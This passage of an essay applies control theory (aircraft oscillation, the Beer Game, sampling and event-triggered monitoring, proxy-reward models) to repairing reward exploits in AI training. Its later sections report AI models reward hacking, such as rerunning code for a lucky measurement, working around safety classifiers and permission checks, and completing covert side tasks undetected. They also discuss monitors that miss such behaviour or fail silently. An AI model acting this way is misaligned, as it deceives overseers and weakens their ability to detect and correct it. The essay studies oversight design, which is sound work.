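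The clearest measurement comes from refuelling tests of the F-14, an American naval fighter. Its backup control system reduced the maximum speed of the tail surfaces from 35° to 10° per second. The test team knew this could cause an oscillation, so it approached the tanker in small steps. The aircraft handled well to within about 1.5 metres of the basket, the funnel at the end of the tanker's hose. It began to oscillate violently as soon as the refuelling probe made contact. The F-14 rose above the tanker's tail and rolled to 90° before the probe came free.

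It happened again on a later flight, and the instruments showed that the pilot's inputs tripled in the seconds before contact. He had been holding position relative to the tanker's fuselage, but for the last metre he aimed at the basket, so he had to be accurate to inches rather than feet. This is a single flight, and larger inputs can also reflect larger errors rather than higher gain. But with a typical gain margin of 1.5, the control loop becomes unstable well before gain triples. Testing in small steps gave no warning because the pilot's behaviour changed only at the last step.

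People who repair a proxy reward could fall into the same pattern. An exploit that spreads quickly or publicly embarrasses a developer creates pressure for a large patch. This pressure raises the gain just when the exploit's growth leaves the least tolerance for delay. Setting a maximum patch size before any incident gives a team some protection. Restoring an earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, avoids having to choose a patch size.

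This is an inference from aviation, and no experiment on reward repair supports it yet. The comparison also makes reward repair look easier than it is, because training pushes a policy towards exploiting the weaknesses of whoever is correcting it, which does not happen with an aircraft.

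## Forgetting corrections already ordered: supply chains and the bullwhip effect

A pilot sees the aircraft respond within about a second, but managers who order stock may wait weeks for it. That gives them plenty of time to account for orders already on the way, yet many don't. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) illustrates the mistake with a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first hasn't come.

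### The Beer Game and Sterman's ordering rule

Jay Forrester developed the Beer Game at MIT in the late 1950s to teach management students about feedback and delay. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player ships beer to the customer below and orders more from the supplier above, except the factory, which brews its own. An order takes at least four weeks to arrive, or three at the factory, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each week, a case in stock costs $0.50 and a case on backorder costs $1. The players try to minimize their team's total cost, but they may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

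Sterman proposed that players choose their order $O_t$ in week $t$ roughly as follows:

$$O_t=\max\left\{0,\;L_t+\alpha\,(S'-S_t-\beta\,SL_t)\right\}.$$

Here $L_t$ is the demand the player expects, $S_t$ is the stock minus unfilled orders, $SL_t$ is the supply line and $S'$ is a target. The gain $\alpha$ is the fraction of the gap that the player orders each week, and $\beta$ is the fraction of the supply line that the player takes into account. A player with $\beta=1$ counts a case on order as much as a case in the warehouse, while a player with $\beta=0$ ignores each order until it arrives.

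Suppose a factory sells 4 cases a week and has already ordered enough to replace them, but its stock is 12 cases below target. Orders take three weeks to arrive, and the manager tries to close the whole gap at once ($\alpha=1$). For simplicity, the supply line includes only orders beyond the regular 4 cases a week.

| Week | Stock relative to target, $\beta=0$ | Order, $\beta=0$ | Stock relative to target, $\beta=1$ | Order, $\beta=1$ |
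|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | 16 | −12 | 16 |
| 2 | −12 | 16 | −12 | 4 |
| 3 | −12 | 16 | −12 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | +12 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | +24 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | +12 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 15 | −8 | 12 | 0 | 4 |

The manager who ignores the supply line orders the missing 12 cases three times. After the first peak, the stock keeps swinging between 8 cases below target and 16 above it, with a period of 11 weeks. The swings don't grow further because orders can't fall below zero. The manager who counts the supply line orders the 12 cases once. At $\beta=0.34$, the average among Sterman's players, the stock would overshoot by 13 cases.

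### Why full accounting permits fast correction

A manager who ignores the supply line can still avoid these swings by ordering less at a time. In this factory, small swings die out only if $\alpha$ is below 0.62, and the stock approaches its target without overshooting only if $\alpha$ is at most 0.15.

A manager who counts the whole supply line doesn't have to be so cautious. Let $p$ be the part of the gap that no order yet covers. When an order arrives, the gap and the supply line shrink by the same amount, so $p$ stays the same. It changes only when the manager places an order:

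$$p_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,p_t.$$

The delay does not appear in this equation. The manager can order the whole gap at once, however long delivery takes.

This is the Smith predictor again. In the notation used for the simplest loop, with measured error $x$, correction rate $u$, gain $k$ and dead time $T$, Sterman's rule becomes

$$u(t)=k\left[x(t)-\beta\int_{t-T}^{t}u(s)\,ds\right].$$

At $\beta=0$ this is the controller in the shower equation, and at $\beta=1$ it is the Smith predictor. Differentiating it shows what happens in between:

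$$\frac{du(t)}{dt}=-k\beta\,u(t)-k(1-\beta)\,u(t-T).$$

The first term on the right acts without delay, like a plant's own tendency to return to its resting state. If $\beta$ is at least one half, this term is at least as strong as the delayed one, and no dead time can make the loop unstable. At $\beta=0.34$ the dead time must stay below $3.73/k$, compared with $1.57/k$ when the controller ignores the supply line. Even a rough allowance for pending corrections therefore makes the loop much more stable, although it doesn't prevent overshoot.

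### What Sterman's players did

Sterman collected records from four dozen games with students and executives. Players kept the records by hand, so he discarded games with serious bookkeeping errors and analysed the remaining 11, with 44 players. This slightly biased the sample towards people who understood the game well. In every game, customers bought 4 cases a week at first, then 8 from week 5 onwards.

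Factory orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases, around week 20. Unfilled orders reached about 35 cases, then stock climbed to about 40 as the late deliveries arrived. The swings had an average period of 21 weeks. Teams paid ten times as much as they would have with the best settings of Sterman's rule, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$.

The rule explained 71% of the variation in players' orders. The average $\beta$ was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players took more than two thirds of the supply line into account. Two factory managers show the difference that counting the supply line can make. The Grizzly team's manager ordered 65% of the gap each week and ignored the supply line. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, the factory's rose from 4 to 50, and its stock later reached 69. The Suds team's manager corrected 35% of the gap and counted the whole supply line. The distributor's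 orders reached 50 in that game, but the factory's orders varied less than the distributor's because the manager cut back before the shortage peaked.

Afterwards, most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, most drew a large rise followed by a fall. Many were shocked to learn that demand had risen once and then stayed constant.

These results are clear evidence of overshoot, but much weaker evidence of instability in the strict sense. Sterman stopped each game after about 36 weeks, less than two full cycles, which is too early to tell whether the swings would have grown or died out. The players' average settings, $\alpha=0.26$ and $\beta=0.34$, would also be stable for a single player with a delay of three or four weeks, producing a modest overshoot with a period of about 17 weeks. Much of the size of the swings must therefore come from the chain,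 where each player reacts to the overshoot of the player below and empty warehouses delay deliveries further. In *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (2015), Sterman prints a simulation of four players with these average settings among the records of real games and challenges readers to pick it out.

### Rival explanations of the bullwhip effect

The bullwhip effect is the tendency of orders to vary more the further up a supply chain they are placed. In Sterman's games, the variance of factory orders was 5.5 times that of retail orders.

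Some of this amplification is unavoidable. When demand rises, stock falls until new deliveries arrive, so a firm has to order more than it sells for a while to rebuild its stock. Sterman simulates a manufacturer that needs eight weeks to make its product and takes all unfinished goods into account. After customer orders rise by 20%, the manufacturer increases production starts by as much as 42%, then settles at the new level of demand without oscillating. He argues that oscillation occurs only if managers at least partly ignore the delay.

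Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang traced the bullwhip effect in 1997 to four operational causes, which can affect even perfectly rational managers:

- Managers forecast from incoming orders and treat a rise as a sign of more to come.
- When a supplier rations scarce goods, buyers ask for more than they need.
- Firms save up their needs and order in batches.
- Buyers stock up when prices are low.

The Beer Game has no rationing among competing buyers, no reason to order in batches and no price changes. But Sterman's players had to guess at demand, so forecasting could still have contributed to the amplification. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed this cause too. They told 44 business students that weekly demand was equally likely to be any whole number of cases from 0 to 8, and left the statement on the board throughout the game. Under these conditions,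 the best policy is essentially to pass on each order as it comes, which produces no amplification.

The variance of orders still rose at 82% of the links between players. All 44 players gave the supply line less weight than their stock. On average, an extra case in stock reduced the next order by 0.24 cases, but an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03. An informal version with 20 logistics professionals gave similar results, although many of them already knew the game.

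In a second experiment, with another 44 students, Croson and Donohue showed the whole team every player's stock. Orders varied less, especially near the factory, but variance still rose at 69% of the links, and 42 players underweighted the supply line.

The experiments show that a bullwhip effect can occur without the four operational causes, but not how much each cause contributes in real industries, where all of them can operate at once. Sterman finds it hard to believe that individual managers forget their own orders. He suspects that in the real economy they don't know the total under way across their industry. In commercial construction, for example, each developer knows its own projects but not how many buildings its competitors have under way.

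### Language models as players

Several research groups have replaced the human players with language models. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, found that some models, including GPT-4.1, avoided common human biases when choosing how much to stock for a single selling period. The same models had disappointing results in the Beer Game, where earlier orders affect later ones. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that its model players also produced a bullwhip effect and made short-sighted decisions.

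*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. The best configuration used Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, with a spending limit and a coordinating agent that passed on selected information. It cut average costs by up to 80% compared with the student teams. Without the spending limit and coordinating agent, Qwen-3 4B cut costs by 77% and GPT-5 mini by 33%.

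Costs varied widely between identical runs. Over 30 games with the same customer demand, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst game cost 8,644. The standard deviation was 45% of the average for GPT-5 mini, 52% for Llama 4 Maverick and 26% for Qwen-3 4B. With Qwen-3 4B, the differences between runs grew from the retailer to the factory and from week to week, and they persisted even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week.

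Long and colleagues had the model answer each question 10 or 100 times and used the most common order. This should have reduced the differences if they came from random variation in single answers, but the runs remained just as inconsistent. The researchers attribute the instability to poor ordering policies, including neglect of goods on order. Reinforcement learning on simulated games helped much more, lowering Qwen-3 4B's average cost from 1,585 to 952 and its worst from 2,847 to 1,353. Spending limits also helped. Much like a cap on patch size, they restrict the largest corrections without improving the judgement behind them.

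*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) estimates how much of the supply line four recent models take into account when ordering. Its version of the game has daily turns, a port between the factory and an importer, and sometimes a typhoon. Each agent saw its supply line every day. The table compares the models with a rule that uses Sterman's average estimates and with an order-up-to policy, which orders enough each day to bring stock plus supply line back to a fixed target.

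| Who orders | Share of supply line counted | Share of stock gap corrected per day | Cost of the chain in normal weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to policy | 100% | 100% | 593 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 13–28% | 618 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 14–25% | 686 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 18–25% | 852 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | at most 27% | 6–8% | 1,051 |
| Rule with Sterman's averages | 34% | 26% | 1,284 |

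Three of the four models underweighted the supply line much less than people did. Sonnet 5.5 underweighted it more than the human average, and at the retailer and the factory it ordered more when more stock was already on its way. Yet in normal weather none of the four produced a bullwhip effect. Their orders varied less than customer demand at every level, whereas the ordering rule with Sterman's averages raised the variance of factory orders to 3.8 times that of demand. Sonnet 5.5 corrected stock gaps very slowly, and such a low gain leaves little room for overshoot even when an agent neglects the supply line. Its chain was expensive mainly because it held too much stock.

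Neglecting the supply line may have done more harm when a typhoon threatened. While the port was closed, the Sonnet 5.5 agent at the importer ordered about 2 units a day more than usual, although nothing could arrive until the port reopened. The importers run by Sol and Opus 5.5 ordered less. Typhoon warnings raised the cost of the Sonnet 5.5 chain by 169 per run, far more than for the other models. With only four models and 10 patterns of demand, these results don't establish that neglecting the supply line caused the loss. Joo and colleagues also ran every model at a low reasoning setting and with a single wording of the prompt.

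*MANGO Arena* (2026) reports a pilot that tested GPT-6 Luna and two other models on three patterns of demand. Its bullwhip ratios varied widely from one pattern to the next, so a test this small can't settle how newer models compare.

Models are also unreliable substitutes for people in such experiments. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave 11 older models Croson and Donohue's test of shared stock information. Only two reproduced the human result that sharing this information makes orders steadier.

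### Patching again before the first patch acts

A team that repairs a proxy reward can make the diner's mistake. Suppose it reviews an exploit every two weeks, and a patch takes six weeks to reach the model in use. At the first review, the team adds a penalty of the right size. At the next two reviews, the exploit is as common as before, so the team adds the same penalty again. The first penalty takes effect six weeks after the first review, and the other two follow over the next four weeks, bringing the total to three times the size needed.

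This happens only if the patches add up, as cases of beer do. Penalties do, and so do extra training examples that discourage a behaviour, but closing the same loophole in a software test a second time has no further effect. Unlike players of the Beer Game, a team can also withdraw a patch before the training run that would include it begins.

OpenAI's accounts of the goblins and of GPT-4o's sycophancy don't describe a team that patched again because it had forgotten a pending patch. The goblin episode comes closest, but OpenAI knew a fix was coming when it added its stopgap instruction to Codex. Identifying a real case would require the date of each patch, the date it first affected a model in use, and some record of what the team believed in between.

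Sterman's point about construction may apply within a single AI developer. One team could add training data for the reward model, a second could raise a penalty, and a third could change the system prompt, all in response to the same complaint. Each team would remember its own change, but nobody would track the total correction.

A shared list of pending patches would help, but the experiments suggest it isn't enough on its own. Sterman reports that in many of them, players ignored the supply line even though it was clearly visible. It is safer to make the subtraction part of the decision. At each review, the team takes the measured rate, subtracts the declines still expected from pending patches, and patches only what remains.

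Sterman's players looked for the cause of their trouble outside their own decisions. Similarly, a team that sees no improvement could conclude that the exploit is unusually hard to remove and make the next patch larger. Sometimes the team will be right, as when the policy in Beigi and colleagues' experiment switched to an unpatched loophole. An unchanged exploit rate can therefore mean either that a patch has failed or that it has not yet taken effect. The team needs to check whether the model it is measuring was trained with the patch before deciding which.

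## Inspecting at intervals or when something happens

A team that reviews an exploit every two weeks measures nothing between reviews and leaves its last decision in force. This delays corrections and can mislead the team about how the policy behaves. The team could instead run an automatic monitor and act only when it raises an alarm. Control engineers have analyzed the drawbacks of both arrangements.

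### Holding a correction adds half an interval

Computers usually control machines on a fixed schedule. In the standard scheme, described in *Computer Control* by Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén, the computer measures the result every $h$ units of time and calculates a correction, which a hold circuit keeps constant until the next one arrives.

Right after a measurement, the correction reflects current information. Just before the next measurement, that information is $h$ old, so its average age is $h/2$. The effect on a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ confirms this. Holding multiplies the wave by

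$$\frac{1-e^{-i\omega h}}{i\omega h}=\frac{\sin(\omega h/2)}{\omega h/2}\;e^{-i\omega h/2}.$$

The exponential represents a dead time of $h/2$, and the fraction in front of it is close to 1 for slow waves. Lecture slides from the Technion call this half-interval delay a classical rule of thumb. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) recommend about 15 measurements per cycle of the fastest wave that the loop should follow. At 15 measurements per cycle, the hold adds a lag of 12°.

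An exploit that appears at a random moment also waits $h/2$ on average for the next inspection. This is the same delay counted another way, so it should be added only once. Reviews every two weeks lengthen the correction delay by about one week.

*Bandwidth Limits in Control Loops*, a guide to digital power converters, adds the delays from holding, calculation and sensors into one total that limits how fast the loop can correct. One of its converters accepts new commands only twice in each 20-microsecond cycle. The total delay is 20 microseconds if the calculation finishes in time for the next opportunity, but 30 if it finishes slightly late and the command has to wait for the one after. Training runs impose similar deadlines. OpenAI's goblin fix, for example, came too late for GPT-5.5.

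The guide also covers nested control loops. With the tuning it recommends for fast inner loops, the inner loop acts like an extra delay in the outer loop, twice as long as the inner loop's own delay. In reward repair, training is the inner loop, and its response time likewise adds to the correction delay.

### How much to correct at each inspection

When corrections come in steps, the shower equation becomes

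$$x(t+1)=x(t)-k\,x(t-d).$$

Here $t$ counts inspections, $k$ is the fraction of the measured error that the controller removes each time, and $d$ is the dead time in whole intervals. With $d=0$, a correction has taken full effect by the next inspection.

In that case the equation reduces to $x(t+1)=(1-k)\,x(t)$. Every inspection multiplies the error by $1-k$, so it shrinks only if $k$ is between 0 and 2. At $k=1$ the error disappears in one step. If $k$ is between 1 and 2, each correction overshoots, but by less than the one before.

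For $d=1$, try $x(t)=\lambda^t$. Substituting it gives

$$\lambda^2-\lambda+k=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\lambda=\frac{1\pm\sqrt{1-4k}}{2}.$$

The error dies out if both solutions are smaller than 1 in size. For $k$ up to 1/4, both are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error shrinks without oscillating. For larger $k$, they are complex conjugates, which have equal size. Their product is $k$, so each has size $\sqrt k$, and the error dies out only if $k$ is below 1. At $k=1$, an error of 10 repeats the values 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0.

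Levin and May published the general condition in 1976. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-X_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, states it with a cosine, and Kipnis and Komissarova (2006), in *Stability of a Delay Difference System*, use the equivalent sine:

$$0<k<2\cos\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}=2\sin\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}.$$

The sine of a small angle is close to the angle, so the limit is approximately $\frac{\pi}{2}\big/\left(d+\frac12\right)$. This is the limit for a continuous loop with a dead time of $d+\frac12$ intervals, where the extra half interval comes from holding.

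| Dead time $d$, in intervals | Largest stable $k$ | Estimate from the continuous loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.628 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 0.286 |

The estimate is poor only when there is no dead time. The row for $d=2$ also gives the limit of 0.62 for the factory manager who ignored the supply line.

More frequent inspection soon stops helping if most of the delay is dead time. Suppose patches take four weeks to act. With inspections every four weeks, the simplest loop is stable as long as people correct less than 3.6% of the measured error per day. Weekly inspections raise this limit to 5.0%, daily inspections to 5.5%, and continuous measurement to only 5.6%.

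A slow schedule can still work well with a controller designed for it. Wittenmark and colleagues simulated a disk drive arm under a controller designed for continuous measurement. With 0.3 time units between measurements, the arm overshot slightly more than under continuous control, and with 1.4 the loop was unstable. They designed another controller for the longer interval, and it brought the arm to its target in two steps without stronger inputs. Such a design depends on an accurate model of the arm, and nobody has a comparable model of how a policy responds to a patch.

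### Cycles that inspections hide or invent

Suppose the rate of some behaviour rises and falls in a cycle of 10 training steps, and somebody checks it every 9 steps. Each check falls one step earlier in the cycle than the last, so the readings take ten checks to go through a full cycle, and the rate appears to have a period of 90 steps. If the checks come every 10 steps, they always hit the same point in the cycle and the rate appears constant. That constant reading could be the highest rate, the lowest or anything in between.

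Engineers call this aliasing. Waves of frequency $f$ and $f-1/h$ look the same when measured every $h$. In the example, $1/10-1/9=-1/90$, and the minus sign means only that the apparent wave runs backwards. Wittenmark and colleagues give the example of a wave of 0.9 cycles per second that looks like 0.1 cycles per second when measured once a second.

Claude Shannon's 1949 sampling theorem shows that regular measurements determine a signal completely if their frequency is more than twice the highest frequency in the signal. To see a 10-step cycle correctly, somebody would have to check more often than once every 5 steps.

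A false slow wave is harmful in a feedback loop because slow errors are the ones controllers try to remove. People who saw the 90-step wave might strengthen and relax a patch in time with it, and so cause a real 90-step swing in the policy's behaviour.

The remedy is to filter out fast variation before taking the readings, because a real 90-step wave would have produced the same readings, and analysing them afterwards can't distinguish the two. For example, averaging over the last 10 steps cancels a 10-step cycle exactly, but the average describes the behaviour as it was about 4.5 steps ago. Averaging over the whole interval between inspections adds another $h/2$ of delay, which doubles the delay from inspecting at intervals.

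Wittenmark and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a signal that switches between two levels and carries a fast disturbance. A filter removed the disturbance but also blurred the switches. Their filter acts almost like a pure time delay, and they advise designers to include it in their calculations unless measurements are very frequent.

A training run could have regular cycles if, for example, developers rotate through groups of tasks on a fixed schedule. Inspecting at irregular times would then help to expose a cycle, because a regular cycle can't line up with every inspection.

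### Acting only when something happens

Event-triggered control replaces the clock with a condition. The controller keeps watching the error but leaves its last correction in place until the error has changed enough to matter. In a rule that Paulo Tabuada analysed in 2007, the controller acts when

$$|x(t_k)-x(t)|\ge\sigma\,|x(t)|,$$

where $x(t_k)$ is the error at its last action and $\sigma$ is a chosen tolerance.

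In the simplest loop without dead time, the controller acts at error $x(t_k)$ and then holds its correction rate at $k\,x(t_k)$. After a time $s$, the error is $x(t_k)(1-ks)$. The condition is met when $ks=\sigma(1-ks)$, which gives

$$s=\frac{\sigma}{k(1+\sigma)}.$$

With a gain of 0.5 per day and $\sigma=0.5$, the controller acts every 16 hours, each time after the error has fallen by a third. The time between actions stays the same however small the error becomes. Tabuada proved that a broad class of loops has a positive minimum time between actions.

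A badly chosen trigger can fire infinitely often within a finite time, which engineers call Zeno behaviour. Scheres, Heemels and Postoyan (2022) call such a scheme useless in practice, since nobody can implement it and it saves no communication compared with checking at fixed intervals.

*On minimum inter-event times in event-triggered control* (2013) finds that, for several popular triggers, arbitrarily small disturbances can also remove the minimum time between actions. Under Tabuada's rule, for example, the change needed to trigger an action shrinks with the error, so very close to the target almost any disturbance triggers one. Designers can prevent this by adding a fixed minimum threshold or a compulsory pause after each action. In self-triggered control, which Heemels, Johansson and Tabuada described alongside event-triggered control in 2012, the controller calculates at each action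 when it will need to measure again, instead of monitoring continuously.

For reward patches, the pause should be at least as long as the correction delay, unless the team subtracts the expected effect of pending patches. Otherwise the alarm keeps sounding before the first patch has taken effect.

### A threefold advantage that shrinks with dead time

Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, calculated how much better event-triggered corrections can perform than corrections at fixed intervals. In their simplest case, the error changes randomly, with its variance growing by one unit per unit of time, and each correction immediately resets the error to zero.

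If the error is reset at fixed intervals of $h$, its variance rises from 0 to $h$ between resets and averages $h/2$. If the error is instead reset whenever it reaches $D$ or $-D$, the average time between resets is $D^2$. The error then has a triangular distribution, which peaks at zero and falls linearly towards either threshold, with a variance of $D^2/6$.

For a fair comparison, both methods should make the same number of corrections on average, which requires $D^2=h$. The variance is then $h/2$ with a clock and $h/6$ with a trigger, three times smaller. With a clock, many corrections occur when the error is small, and some large errors remain until the next scheduled correction.

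The trigger has a 4.7-fold advantage over ordinary sampling, which holds a correction over the interval instead of resetting the error at once. Åström and Bernhardsson also found a larger advantage when the error grows by itself and corrections are infrequent. Both conditions apply to a spreading exploit.

The comparison counts corrections and treats measurement as free. A triggered controller has to measure all the time, or at least much more often than it acts. The calculation also leaves out dead time. Suppose that every correction acts after a dead time $T$, and the controller keeps account of pending corrections. Random movement during the dead time then adds $T$ to both variances, and the ratio becomes

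$$\frac{h/2+T}{h/6+T}.$$

The advantage falls from 3 to about 1.3 when $T$ equals $h$, and to 1.08 when $T$ is four times $h$. A trigger therefore helps most with actions that work quickly, such as restoring an earlier model, and adds little when the response is a patch that needs months of retraining.

### Checkpoints and monitors in training runs

AI developers both test models at checkpoints and monitor them in between. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, the company takes snapshots of the model at various points during training. Unless otherwise noted, the card's evaluations are of the final snapshots. Testing a final snapshot can reveal a fault before release, but not when the fault arose or whether it was still growing. The card also reports a review of training data for reward hacking, lying and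 signs that the model was thinking about how a grader would score it.

Formal reports add further delay. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers events only up to July 15, which he considers a long gap at the current pace of development.

Anthropic reported large-scale monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, using its internal activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, describes an automated pipeline that flags a transcript when a feature (an internal pattern associated with some concept) reaches its 99th percentile. The flagged transcripts included episodes of strategic manipulation and bypassed security. This is a trigger rule, but a flag leads to a closer look at the transcript, not directly to a patch.

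Setting the threshold at a percentile keeps the amount of review predictable. But if developers recalculate the threshold for each batch of transcripts, they flag the same share whether the model is getting better or worse. If they fixed it in advance, the flagged share would change with the model's behavior.

Monitoring can also cover far more behaviour than a test. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A random sample of 1,000 completions would have less than a 10% chance of containing any such case. A test can do better than random sampling if its designers know which situations provoke the behaviour.

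How often to check during training depends on how early the warning of an exploit appears. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, it appeared 12 to 17 steps before the model turned to the remaining loophole. Checking every 10 steps would guarantee a check within this warning period, while checking every 50 steps would give at best about a one-in-three chance of one. Developers could also schedule checks by how far the policy has moved since the last one, for which there is a separate theoretical bound.

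These numbers come from one small experiment, but they suggest using monitors and evaluations for different purposes. Lightweight monitors can run at every step and trigger a pause in training, which takes effect immediately. Resource-intensive evaluations can run on a schedule and test for faults that the monitors don't cover.

### Errors that never set off the alarm

A trigger responds only to what its signal measures. In Perrier's model, the signal is a weighted sum of the policy's parameters, so any change that leaves this sum the same can grow indefinitely without setting off the trigger, however low the threshold.

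In the goblin episode, a monitor that checked a fixed list of words would not have raised an alarm if the list left out "goblin". Lowering the alarm threshold on the evaluations that missed GPT-4o's sycophancy would hardly have helped.

A monitor built around old exploits is especially likely to miss new ones. *Reward Hacking*, another summary of Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, describes exploits that earlier models had not shown. In one case, according to its notes, the model ran the same code repeatedly to get a lucky measurement. A monitor that recorded only the best measurement would have counted this as progress. According to the same summary, Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts with tools that summarize text in repeated stages. This kind of review doesn't require a list of known exploits, but it can miss what the summaries leave out.

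A trigger can also fail completely without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of harmful biological content and the logging of flagged conversations, so none reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. A training monitor could fail in the same way, though these filters were not monitoring a training run.

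People can notice when the report from a scheduled inspection is missing, but if they inspect only when a monitor raises an alarm, silence can mean either that nothing has happened or that the monitor is broken. Developers can tell the two apart by regularly planting a known exploit and checking that the alarm sounds. They can also schedule inspections of raw transcripts, including those the monitor did not flag.

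Training can weaken the signal too. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a forum post about training that penalized a model's written reasoning, warns that selecting against observed reward hacking may push a model towards hacks that are more likely to go undetected, though it does not measure this effect. According to Anthropic's card, Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. So if alarms fall after a patch, the exploit may have become rarer or the monitor may have become worse at detecting it.

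## How far an optimizer may move between corrections

Training keeps changing the policy while people wait for the next inspection or for a patch to take effect. A proxy reward that was good enough at the last review can therefore do harm if it stays in use too long, even if nobody overcorrects. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how far an optimizer can safely go before people replace its proxy.

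### A proxy that leaves some values out

In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes that people care about. Utility, the measure of how good a state is for people, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, one attribute can rise only if another falls. The optimizer receives a proxy that covers some of the attributes and gradually changes the world to raise the proxy.

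Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue $A$, the quality of engagement $B$, the diversity of content $C$ and the well-being of the community $D$. Utility is the sum of the four, and users' finite attention limits the sum of their squares:

$$U=A+B+C+D,\qquad A^2+B^2+C^2+D^2\le100.$$

Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

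Suppose the system starts with $A=B=1$ and $C=D=7$, and no attribute can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. If the optimizer raises revenue and engagement equally, utility also rises at first, because both were scarce, and peaks at 20 when all four attributes equal 5. Nothing in the proxy makes the optimizer stop there. Utility falls back to 16 when $A=B=7$ and $C=D=1$, and ends at 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero.

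The main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing a fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives utility down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is. First, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough for the chosen $u$. If the first condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this result.

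The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among feasible states with utility of at least $u$. From there, the optimizer can raise the score further by taking a little from an omitted attribute and adding it to one in the proxy. The highest scores therefore lie outside the acceptable states, and an optimizer that keeps raising its score must leave them. In the example, the floor at zero limits the loss.

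Listing every attribute doesn't solve the problem either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off wrongly. Their theorem implies that, in the recommendation example, optimizing some proxy of this kind puts all the attention into a single attribute. Utility is then 10, lower than with the proxy that omits two attributes. They prove that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

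### Replacing the proxy at regular intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let a person inspect the state at intervals of $\delta$ and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimizer off. These checks don't help if the optimizer may raise its proxy in any way. If the proxy is ad revenue, for example, the optimizer could raise it by 0.01 a day while lowering well-being by 100 a day. Because such an optimizer can do net harm in an arbitrarily short time, the best anyone can guarantee is zero gain, by switching it off immediately.

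To get a more useful result, they assume that the optimizer is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for those in the proxy. The person then chooses the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a small increase divided by the resources the increase uses. In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value $s$ is $1/(2s)$, so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 0.07 for diversity and well-being.

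Moving resources from less sensitive attributes to more sensitive ones raises utility, at least for small changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that around the current state there is a neighbourhood in which any efficient increase in the proxy leaves true utility higher than it was. If that neighbourhood has radius $r$ and the optimizer's speed is at most $v$, then utility is sure to rise from one review to the next when

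$$v\,\delta<r.$$

To find $r$ in the example, we use the worst efficient path, which raises ad revenue alone at the expense of well-being alone. Utility peaks at 18 when both equal 5, then falls back to 16 at $A=7$ and $D=1$, the reverse of their starting values. This state is $\sqrt{6^2+6^2}\approx8.49$ units from the start, and no efficient path eliminates the gain in utility at a shorter distance. If the optimizer moves half a unit per day, people must review the proxy at least every 16 days.

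Hadfield-Menell puts the idea less formally in a podcast interview, Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021). If people can update a proxy "fast enough", it only has to provide "local directions of improvement" and need not define what they want in the long run.

### Adding dead time

The original model has no dead time, since each new proxy takes effect immediately, but it is easy to extend. Suppose a new proxy takes effect a time $T$ after the review on which people based it. It stays in force until the next one replaces it, which happens $\delta+T$ after that same review. By then the state may have moved $v(\delta+T)$ from the one people saw, so the condition becomes

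$$v\,(\delta+T)<r_T.$$

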